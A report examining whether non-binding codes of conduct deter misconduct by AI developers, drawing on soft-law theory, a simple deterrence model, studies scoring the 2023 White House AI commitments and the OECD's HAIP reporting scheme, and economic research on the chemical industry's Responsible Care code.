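# Whether non-binding codes of conduct can deter misconduct in AI development

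## What a non-binding code is and how it could deter anyone

A code of conduct is a written set of expected behaviours that companies or governments publicly endorse. Many codes are what lawyers call soft law, meaning rules or promises that are meant to guide conduct but are not legally binding in themselves. Hard law, such as a statute or a ratified treaty, binds the parties it covers, and a court or regulator can often act on a breach.

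Soft law on AI includes both guidelines from international bodies and promises by developers. BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* cites two prominent examples of the first kind, the AI Principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted in 2019 and the ethics recommendation that UNESCO adopted in 2021. The promises listed in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) include the commitments that the White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit ("frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University counted 634 AI soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 to 2019. Only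 about 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation.

Deterrence means that a party avoids a breach because it expects to lose more than it would gain. Statutes deter with fines and prison, but a non-binding code imposes neither, so any deterrent effect has to come from other consequences.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

International relations scholars measure how law-like a commitment is on three scales: obligation, precision and delegation (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, *The Concept of Legalization*, 2000). Obligation is how far the commitment legally binds a party, so that others may bring legal claims over a breach. Precision is how unambiguously the text specifies the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts or arbitrators, have to interpret the rules, apply them and resolve disputes.

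How binding a rule is, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives an outside body can vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water binds its parties and is quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to an outside body. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition of "legal" so that one could still ask whether making a rule more legal makes parties obey it.

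Scholars disagree about where soft law starts. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, quoted by Beard (2017) in *Soft Law's Failure on the Horizon*, hold that it begins once an arrangement weakens on any of the three scales (obligation, precision and delegation). By that definition, a binding but very vague treaty would count as soft law. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, keep the term for non-binding instruments. This report uses the term their way from here on, as lawyers more commonly do, and treats precision and delegation as ways in which one piece of soft law differs from another.

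One kind of non-binding code is a safety framework, a company's published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague declaration, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights when the UN adopted it | Low: openly aspirational | Low | Low |
| Company safety framework | Low: the company can rewrite it | Mixed: higher where it ties a stated safeguard to a stated threshold | Low, unless the company gives an outside auditor real authority |
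| Statute capping emissions of a pollutant | High | High | High: courts interpret it and agencies enforce it |

The framework's weak point is that it delegates rule-making to the laboratories. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several AI governance arrangements and finds that frontier laboratories design their own commitments, define the risks, choose the evaluation criteria and revise the commitments unilaterally. It rates these commitments as the weakest institutional design in its sample.

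Letting companies interpret a code themselves weakens it most when the wording is vague. American antitrust law forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade", a vague phrase that works as hard law because courts have spent decades deciding what it covers. Abbott and colleagues observe that where no such authority exists, the actors a vague norm is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. A company that promises "adequate" safeguards and decides for itself what is adequate will seldom conclude that it has broken its promise. Precise wording is not enough on its own, because a detailed text can also spell out loopholes.

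### What a breach can cost without a court

Guzman and Meyer identify three consequences for a state that breaks an international commitment, binding or not: lost reputation, retaliation, and reciprocal non-compliance, in which the other parties stop keeping their side. All three also apply to companies. A company known for breaking its word may lose customers, pay more for capital and struggle to recruit. Other signatories may expel it or refuse to cooperate with it. Some laws also punish false public statements, so a promise nobody could enforce directly may still become evidence in a deception case.

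The best measurements of reputational cost come from finance. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) studied 40 cases between 2001 and January 2011 in which British authorities sanctioned listed companies or their subsidiaries. At that time the authorities announced each case only once, at the end of the investigation, together with the fine and any compensation. The researchers could therefore measure the fall in the share price around one date, subtract what the company had to pay, and treat the remainder, which was nearly nine times the size of the fines, as lost reputation.

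The average combines cases that differed sharply by who was hurt. In the 26 cases where the misconduct hurt customers or investors, the reputational loss was 2.31% of the company's market value. In the 14 cases where it hurt outsiders, for instance through weak controls on money laundering, the loss was not statistically significant. People who trade with a firm change their terms when they learn that it cheats people like them, but they have less reason to do so when it cheats strangers. In a column for VoxEU, the same researchers concluded that legal penalties should be much greater for harm to third parties.

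The British evidence suggests that markets would punish an AI developer that misleads paying customers about privacy, but might well ignore one that skips a promised test of whether its model could help with biological weapons. Misled customers can take their business elsewhere, whereas the skipped test puts the general public at risk, and the public has no contract with the developer. This evidence is an imperfect guide to AI codes, because the cases involved official findings under binding rules. A broken code usually comes with no official finding, so the market has less to react to. None of the cases involved a catastrophe, which could frighten customers as well as bystanders. The study also did not cover employees, who do have contracts with the company.

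Guzman and Meyer point out that retaliation also hurts the party that retaliates, so each member of a large group would rather leave it to someone else. Reputation deters less than it could because outsiders often cannot see what happened, and the injured party cannot credibly show who was at fault without an impartial adjudicator.

Reciprocal non-compliance is an odd penalty among competing AI developers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, the others face market incentives to follow. If they do, the first laboratory may lose some of its advantage, but the public also loses the code's protection.

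### Why anyone would choose soft law

Despite this weakness, soft law is popular, partly because it is quick to adopt. Treaties and statutes need long negotiation and formal approval, while a code can take effect when its signatories announce it. A code is also easier to revise, and any organisation in any country can write or join one, so a single code can cover companies and governments from several legal systems. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* adds that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting a goal and pursue aims other than reducing their legal exposure.

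Guzman and Meyer give two less obvious reasons for choosing non-binding rules, both developed for states. First, international penalties destroy value. Damages in a lawsuit go from the violator to the victim, but a trade reprisal or a ruined reputation hurts the violator without compensating the victim. Parties that expect some breaches may therefore sensibly prefer milder penalties. Second, today's rule may be a bad one tomorrow, so it can help to let a party depart from it with little penalty and move the others towards something better. That reasoning suits AI development, where a safety test can go out of date within months, although a party that is simply cheating would benefit from the same leniency.

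Soft law can also become binding. The UN General Assembly's 1986 principles on observing the Earth from space were non-binding, and Beard describes how numerous states then wrote them into binding licensing rules. Burri's *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* traces a similar path from ethical principles for AI to the European Commission's 2021 proposal for a regulation. A signatory that expects a code to become law may treat it as an early draft of that law.

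Supporters of hard law object on several grounds. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) finds that AI soft law has outpaced legislation and now overlaps and competes with itself. Beard accepts that non-binding texts have helped with technical matters in space law but considers them a poor tool for regulating weapons among states that distrust each other. The objection most relevant to deterrence follows from Guzman and Meyer's own account: the low penalty that makes a code easy to join also makes it easy to break. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, by the team behind the 634-programme database, reaches a compatible view, identifying credible indirect enforcement and a perception of legitimacy as the two factors that marked the more effective programmes.

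### The deterrence condition

Simple arithmetic brings these costs together. A party that weighs only expected gains and losses will break a code when

G > p × q × (1 − e) × L

G is what the party gains from the breach. The chance of detection, p, is the chance that someone other than the violator learns that the breach happened and who committed it. q is the chance that a detected breach is penalized if no exception excuses it, and e is the chance that an exception does excuse it. An exception is any clause, or any right kept outside the text, that lets a party depart from the commitment without counting as a violator. L is the party's loss if it is penalized.

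Suppose a developer would gain $40 million by skipping a promised safety test and launching early, but would lose $100 million if customers and partners punished it for breaking its promise.

| Invented scenario | p | q | e | Expected loss | Does the code deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak detection, no exception | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $25m | No |
| Strong detection, no exception | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | $45m | Yes |
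| Strong detection, with an exception | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $27m | No |

Better detection makes an ineffective code deter misconduct, but the exception then undoes the improvement. Even a narrower exception would do this, since with p at 0.9 and q at 0.5, deterrence fails once e exceeds one in nine. With e at 0.4, the loss L would have to grow from $100 million to about $148 million to restore deterrence. Because the terms multiply, a high value for one cannot make up for a zero in another, so even perfect detection deters nobody if no penalty ever follows.

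The interwar limits on warships failed despite being legally binding. According to the historian Robert Kaufman, cited in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations of the Washington Naval Treaty, and domestic politics held back a response to those it knew of or suspected. So the chance of detection, p, was low, and so was the chance of a response to a detected violation, q.

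Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, whose work Downs and colleagues criticise, argued that likely discovery deters cheating even without sanctions, because it reduces the benefit. In the terms above, a higher p would also shrink G. This holds where the gain depends on secrecy, but a developer that launches a month early by skipping a test keeps that head start even if the omission is discovered.

The value of e depends heavily on who decides whether an exception applies. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states restrict certain rights in a public emergency, but a court reviews the state's claim. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". A party that judges its own exception can use it to excuse almost anything.

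Nobody can measure these quantities with much confidence, and the condition does not account for signatories who keep their promises out of conviction. It is still useful for showing where a particular code is weak.

### When compliance proves little

Everyone may obey a code without it having deterred anyone, because it may require only what they would have done anyway. In the 1990s Chayes and Chayes, among others, pointed to the high rate at which states kept their treaties and inferred that enforcement hardly mattered. In their view, most violations came from unclear texts, limited capacity or changed circumstances. Downs and colleagues replied with an analogy. A school board member hears equally few wrong notes from orchestras in a district that has cut rehearsals and in one that has not, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that the orchestras with fewer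 rehearsals switched to easier music.

States tend to choose treaties they can comply with, so Downs and colleagues ask how deep a commitment is, meaning how far it requires parties to depart from what they would have done without it. In their illustrative model, two countries would set tariffs of 100% without a treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishment, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. To deter cheating, the penalty has to match what the cheater stands to gain, regardless of the harm done.

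Downs and colleagues give mixed historical evidence for their model. They note that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, and that trade rules gained stronger enforcement as they became more demanding. But the arms agreements at the end of the Cold War required steep reductions with little enforcement. They concede that this case is hard to classify, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have disarmed anyway.

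A promise is shallow when G in the deterrence condition is close to zero. A developer that already tests its models for dangerous capabilities gains nothing by breaking a promise to test them, so it will comply whether or not there is a penalty. Comparing signatories with non-signatories does not establish whether a code changes behavior, because careful companies may be the ones that sign. This is the selection effect. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, raised the problem for treaties, asking whether states comply because they committed themselves or because of the conditions that led them to sign. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) responded that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them, so evidence of selection does not rule out an effect on behavior.

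Soft law can still be demanding. Guzman and Meyer argue that a state that agrees to leave a text non-binding should be able to get stricter terms in return. AI developers may have made that trade, or they may have accepted codes that are both non-binding and undemanding. The best evidence is how they acted when keeping their promises became expensive.

The same four questions apply to each case that follows:

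- **What did the signatories promise?** The answer should show whether the text was precise enough to break and whether it asked for more than they were already doing.
- **Who could see a breach?** A regulator, a rival, an employee or an outside auditor might detect one, or only the company itself.
- **What did a breach cost?** This covers both the size of the loss and the odds that anyone would impose it.
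- **What excused it?** An exception may appear in the text or rest on a right kept outside it, and the party that invokes it may also be the one that judges it.

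## The 2023 White House commitments: what scoring the signatories showed

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which contains the July text, describes them as only a first step towards binding obligations.

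The companies promised to:

1. have their own staff and outside experts "red-team" new models, meaning attack them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour, with attention to weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias
2. share information with governments and each other about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it
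4. encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses, for example by paying rewards known as bug bounties
5. develop watermarks or other ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate
7. prioritise research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and help the public understand the technology

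Most of these promises don't make clear what would count as breaking them. The companies promised "robust" red-teaming, for instance, but the text doesn't specify how much would be enough.

### Which models the promises covered

In July, commitments that mentioned particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the threshold to the most advanced model that the signatory itself had produced.

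The change mattered most to companies behind the leaders. If a company whose best model was much weaker than GPT-4 released a better one that was still weaker than GPT-4, the July wording called for neither red-teaming nor a public report, while the September wording called for both because the new model beat the company's previous best. For a company already at the frontier, the two tests were nearly the same.

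Neither wording covered a new model weaker than the company's best, such as a small, cheap version that might reach far more users. It was unclear whether "current" meant the day of signing or the day of release. If it meant the day of signing, the July clause would eventually cover almost every major model, since most would surpass the GPT-4 of 2023, but if it meant the day of release, the clause would cover only models that surpassed the industry's best at that time. The September document does not list its signatories, so it is unclear whether the first seven companies took on the new clause.

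The September text also gave companies more ways to excuse themselves. They now had to give attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to share information only in ways consistent with privacy law, regulations and their contracts. A company could decide for itself that self-replication was irrelevant to its model. The new scope clause brought more releases under the code, but these qualifiers raised e, the chance in the deterrence condition that an exception excuses a breach.

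### How a promise became a score

The White House set up no mechanism to monitor the commitments and promised only to "remind" the companies of their responsibilities. The fullest check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by the university researchers Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, and applied them to all 16 companies, making 480 judgements in total.

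The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise.

Two of the researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so 76% is less agreement than it sounds. Wang and colleagues name the ambiguous wording of the commitments as a core source of the disagreement. If two careful readers often differ over whether a company has met a commitment, its customers are unlikely to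 agree that it has violated one.

For example, the scoring divided the commitment on model weights into three indicators: whether the company had security controls specifically for its weights, whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limited access to staff who needed it.

| Company | Security for weights | Insider-threat programme | Limited access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
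| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Meta | No | No | No | 0% |

OpenAI earned its two points by describing secure research environments and an internal service that controls access to the weights, but the researchers found no evidence of an insider-threat programme. Anthropic's safety framework mentioned such a programme, but its description of access controls did not specifically cover weights, so Anthropic lost that point.

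The researchers were strict about evidence, and Meta, Inflection, IBM and Nvidia all scored zero. Meta said it intended to detect insider threats but offered no evidence that it had started. Inflection restricted access to its data and code but did not mention weights. IBM and Nvidia sell security services, yet neither clearly disclosed using them on its own models.

The average for this commitment depends on how Palantir is scored. The study's abstract gives 17%, with 11 companies at zero, and its introduction lists Palantir among them. The average is 23% in the detailed results, where the researchers gave Palantir full marks by default on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models. Either way, ten other companies had published nothing that satisfied any of the three indicators.

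### Who scored well, and on what

The average score across all 30 indicators was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

The companies scored best on commitments that required little sacrifice. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. All 16 had also joined a forum for developing shared safety standards, a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models directly. They were also the only two to show red-teaming for every danger on the list. One would expect this pattern if companies mainly kept the promises they had little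 to gain from breaking.

Companies received some of their points for commitments that did not apply to them. Watermarking had the highest average score, at 92%, but half of the companies received full marks because their flagship models produced no sound or images. Such cases, including Palantir's default marks on model weights and one for Amazon on audio, account for 36 of the 256 points awarded. Leaving these cases out lowers the overall average from 53% to just under 50%.

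The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI, averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. These two comparisons largely overlap, since the Forum's only members in the sample were six of the seven July signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. This is only one company, but its score suggests that signing early had little effect by itself.

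Membership also raised scores directly, because it could satisfy two of the 30 indicators, on sharing information with other companies and on sharing it through a restricted forum. Those two indicators account for about seven of the 33 or 34 percentage points between members and non-members. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories scored higher than the September ones because their business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect.

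### An unproven promise and a broken one

A zero meant that the researchers had not found enough public evidence. Proving that a company broke a promise requires showing that the promise applied, what it required, and that the company did not do it. Most of the zeros are not nearly enough to prove that. Salesforce, for example, scored zero for internal red-teaming even though it reported 19 internal exercises. Nothing showed that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security, so outsiders could not tell whether Salesforce had kept its promise.

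The low scores on model weights are particularly hard to interpret as misconduct, because a developer has a strong commercial reason to guard its weights and a good security reason not to describe how. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that for each indicator, at least one company had given public evidence of meeting it, so the others could probably disclose more without harm.

The case for a breach is stronger where companies promised to publish information. Under the public reporting commitment, reports should include the results of adversarial testing. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta described how they tested their flagship models but did not publish the results. If the commitment covered those models, the four companies appear to have broken it.

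Wang and colleagues treat public reporting as the only commitment that required disclosure, but the red-teaming commitment also says companies will disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in their public reports. A company that published nothing about its red-teaming of a covered model therefore has less of an excuse than one that published nothing about how it secures its model weights.

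A point does not prove that a company kept its promise, because the evidence is the company's own account. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for partnering with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

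A developer that failed to secure its model weights and one that secured them but published nothing about it would both score zero. This weakens deterrence, because customers, investors and recruits cannot punish the negligent developer if they cannot tell it from the careful one. The chance of detecting negligence, p, is then very low unless an employee speaks out or someone steals the weights.

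The scores also cannot show whether signing changed anything, because the researchers did not score the companies as they stood before July 2023 or any company that had not signed. Some of the credited conduct appears to predate the commitments, in which case they cannot have caused it. Meta earned a point for a climate partnership that the study documents with a 2022 source, and the source for Salesforce's point on protecting children dates from 2019.

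A year after the first signing, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and reporting by outsiders. Her findings broadly match the scores, but they are only a partial check because they too relied heavily on what the companies chose to disclose.

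### Three proposals for better commitments

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, targeted and open to public verification. A precise commitment should state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A targeted commitment should fit a company's place in the supply chain, so that a company without its own models is not asked to secure model weights. They cite a 2024 set of White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because the two companies run different platforms.

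For verification, the researchers suggest that each company publish a report, for instance six months after signing, on what it did under each commitment and whether it would have done so anyway. Some companies had already published accounts of their progress, but assessed themselves generously. Meta counted publishing information about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments. Salesforce cited a bug bounty programme without specifying that it covered its AI systems. The researchers preferred Anthropic's progress page, which matches each promise to particular actions, though they did not treat it as proof that Anthropic had kept its promises.

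These proposals would mostly raise p. None of them penalizes a breach, so they would deter misconduct only if customers, investors or governments reacted to what they learned.

### The G7 code and the reports nobody checks

The main international attempt to close the disclosure gap came from the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. In October 2023 it issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023). Many of the code's 11 voluntary actions resemble the White House commitments, including red-teaming, securing weights, labelling AI-generated content and publishing reports on new models. Others concern technical standards, personal data and intellectual property. Much of the code applies only "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", which leaves companies to judge what it requires of them.

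Unlike the White House, the G7 did not collect signatures from named companies, but it promised to develop ways of monitoring how organisations applied the code. It gave the task to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which opened a voluntary reporting scheme in February 2025. Organisations originally answered 39 open questions on topics such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD published the answers.

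By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. The organisations that reported range from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. Only seven of the 16 White House signatories have reported: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Apple, IBM, Meta and Nvidia are among the nine that have not, although Meta helped to design the framework, according to *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025).

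The scheme therefore makes it easy to see who has not reported. When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 in May, it named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to file a report under it. Fewer than half of them had a 2026 report on the public list by the end of November, and Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among those missing. The OECD had encouraged them to report by 1 September but accepts submissions at any time, so these pledges are unfulfilled but not yet clearly broken. Anyone can still check them in a few minutes, unlike a promise to protect model weights.

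The OECD states that it does not review, screen or verify reports before publication, and that taking part in the scheme does not certify compliance with the code. A company can therefore gain some credit for openness without anyone in the scheme checking whether its answers are true.

*Shaping trustworthy AI*, the OECD's review of the first 19 reports, found that all participants reported several layers of protection against AI risks, from technical safeguards to real-time monitoring. This finding is based on what the companies wrote about themselves. The review also found that openness about training data was inconsistent, and that firms selling to other businesses often gave information about their systems only to clients.

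Comparing the reports is difficult too. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on the first 24 reports, a survey of 110 people and interviews with some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific systems, and one focused more on a particular model. Some organisations wrote as developers of AI and others as users of it. This flexibility let very different organisations take part but left readers little basis for comparing them. The paper recommends clarifying who the reports are for and strengthening verification of their contents.

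The scheme may do some good inside companies. Ema and colleagues interviewed people at 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations, and many said preparing the answers had improved coordination between departments. But some organisations had mostly rearranged information that was already public. Their motives for taking part ranged from influencing regulators to reassuring business clients. One interviewee thought recognition from shareholders and institutional investors could become a strong incentive to take part, which implies that these investors were not yet paying much attention.

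Version 2.0 partly provides the targeting that Wang and colleagues wanted. It has a more structured format and separates model developers, application developers and organisations that deploy AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. But *Unmitigated?* (2026), an analysis of the measures companies report against AI risks, finds that organisations still do not have to disclose which risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could describe its risk management process without naming any risks. The analysis recommends reporting against a fixed list of controls, such as the 72 subcategories in the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, so that readers could compare companies and follow them over time.

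Companies may resist that kind of comparison. When Ema and colleagues showed participants a sample ranking of the reports, some objected strongly. The researchers concluded that simple rankings could discourage companies from reporting, and that outside audits might work better through a separate mechanism. Their concern is reasonable, because companies can leave a voluntary scheme at any time, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to leave. But without comparison or audit, a careless company's report can look much like a careful one's.

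## Codes without penalties: the chemical industry's record and a model of an AI race

No study of an AI code appears to have compared signatories with similar companies that did not sign. Economists have made that comparison several times for Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code of conduct, because US law requires larger factories to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners have joined.

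The chemical industry adopted its Responsible Care code at the end of the 1980s, after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and that only people living near a plant distinguished one company from another. Accidents at careless companies hurt careful ones too, and no company could repair the industry's reputation alone. The industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, therefore made the code a condition of membership.

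The code contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. Companies promised an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" of whatever size they chose, and King and Lenox note that a programme to use less office paper could have satisfied that clause. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. The association let companies "move at the pace that's right for them", which any member could use to excuse slow progress. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's stated policy was to expel persistent violators, but it had never expelled anyone, and antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

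### Dirtier companies joined

King and Lenox took their data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register of factory emissions that began in 1987. They covered 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The participating firms owned about a third of the facilities.

The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated each facility's normal emissions for a given year from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

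Firms were more likely to join if they polluted more than their size and sector would predict, belonged to a dirtier sector, were larger, or had names or brands that business students recognised. This selection effect is the opposite of the one Wang and colleagues suspected among the White House signatories. A heavily polluting company has more to gain from a respectable label, provided that nobody checks its conduct.

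King and Lenox compared how quickly members and non-members improved from year to year, allowing for starting emissions, size, sector and visibility. Members improved more slowly relative to their sectors. The gap was modest, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. When they compared each firm only with itself, which removes any lasting difference between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak, however, because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990.

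Compared with the years before the code, non-members' yearly cuts in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' cuts grew by less than two. This difference stayed significant even when the researchers compared each firm with itself. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned outsiders' attention towards the companies that had not joined. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. But there is no evidence in the data that joining sped up a company's clean-up.

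The industry's totals alone would not have revealed this. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and the association could have credited its code. Lenox attributed the decline mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### More pollution, fewer accidents

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied the question again using more years of data and a different way of handling selection. In an early version of their paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they criticise King and Lenox for relying on noisy reports of factory output, in which a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

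Their own method needed something that made a plant's owner more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at that plant. For companies with several plants, they used the circumstances of the other plants. Suppose political pressure in New Jersey makes Dow Chemical more likely to join. Its Louisiana plant then becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana, so a change in pollution there is better evidence of the code's effect. The method assumes that a cleaner process developed in New Jersey does not also make it much cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana. For their full sample, which included single-plant companies, they used other predictors, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the code existed.

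Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, applied this method to data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of that decline.

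The raw trends, by contrast, favored members. The early version reports that members' plants cut their air pollution per employee by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% for other plants. But members started out dirtier, and King and Lenox had found that dirty firms tended to improve faster anyway. Anyone who compared the two groups without accounting for which kinds of firms joined would have attributed the difference to the code.

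The size of the increase is less certain than the lack of a reduction. The early version, which used a somewhat smaller sample, found no average effect in most of its tests and increases of 7% to 9% in a few. None of the average results in either version, or in King and Lenox, favours the code.

The code does appear to have reduced accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years. They counted accidents at work that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents a year per 100 plants, against 1.12 at other plants. After correcting for the kinds of company that joined, however, the researchers estimated that the code had prevented about three accidents a year per 100 members' plants, a reduction of 69%.

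That figure is probably too high. It implies that members' plants would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 without the code, nearly four times the rate at other plants. The same method implies that, without the code, accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of related safety standards would have occurred at a rate of 6.7 per 100, which is impossible if the rate for all accidents would have been 4.3. The main estimate was significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. When the researchers matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That would still be a substantial benefit, so the code probably made plants safer, though by an uncertain amount.

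Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point to companies' costs to explain why the same code worked for accidents but failed for pollution. An accident brings liability and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent many accidents by paying attention. Responsible Care encouraged that attention by requiring chief executives to sign the annual reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the law did not regulate several of the chemicals in the inventory, so a company that spent the money might get little back.

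In the deterrence condition, the gain from breaking the promise, G, was small for accidents and large for pollution, while the code's own penalty was close to zero for both. Embarrassment in front of other executives could change a company's decision only where the company already had its own reasons to comply. The victims also differed, since the accidents mostly hurt workers, who deal with the company directly, while pollution hurts neighbours, who often do not. The British evidence on share prices showed a similar divide.

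### What outside certification changed

Campaigners doubted the code long before economists did. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group called 192 members' facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered all nine questions. The association added reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

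In 2002 the association decided to require certification by independent auditors. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the new system. Accredited firms began auditing headquarters and plants in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. The association also made members disclose environmental information publicly.

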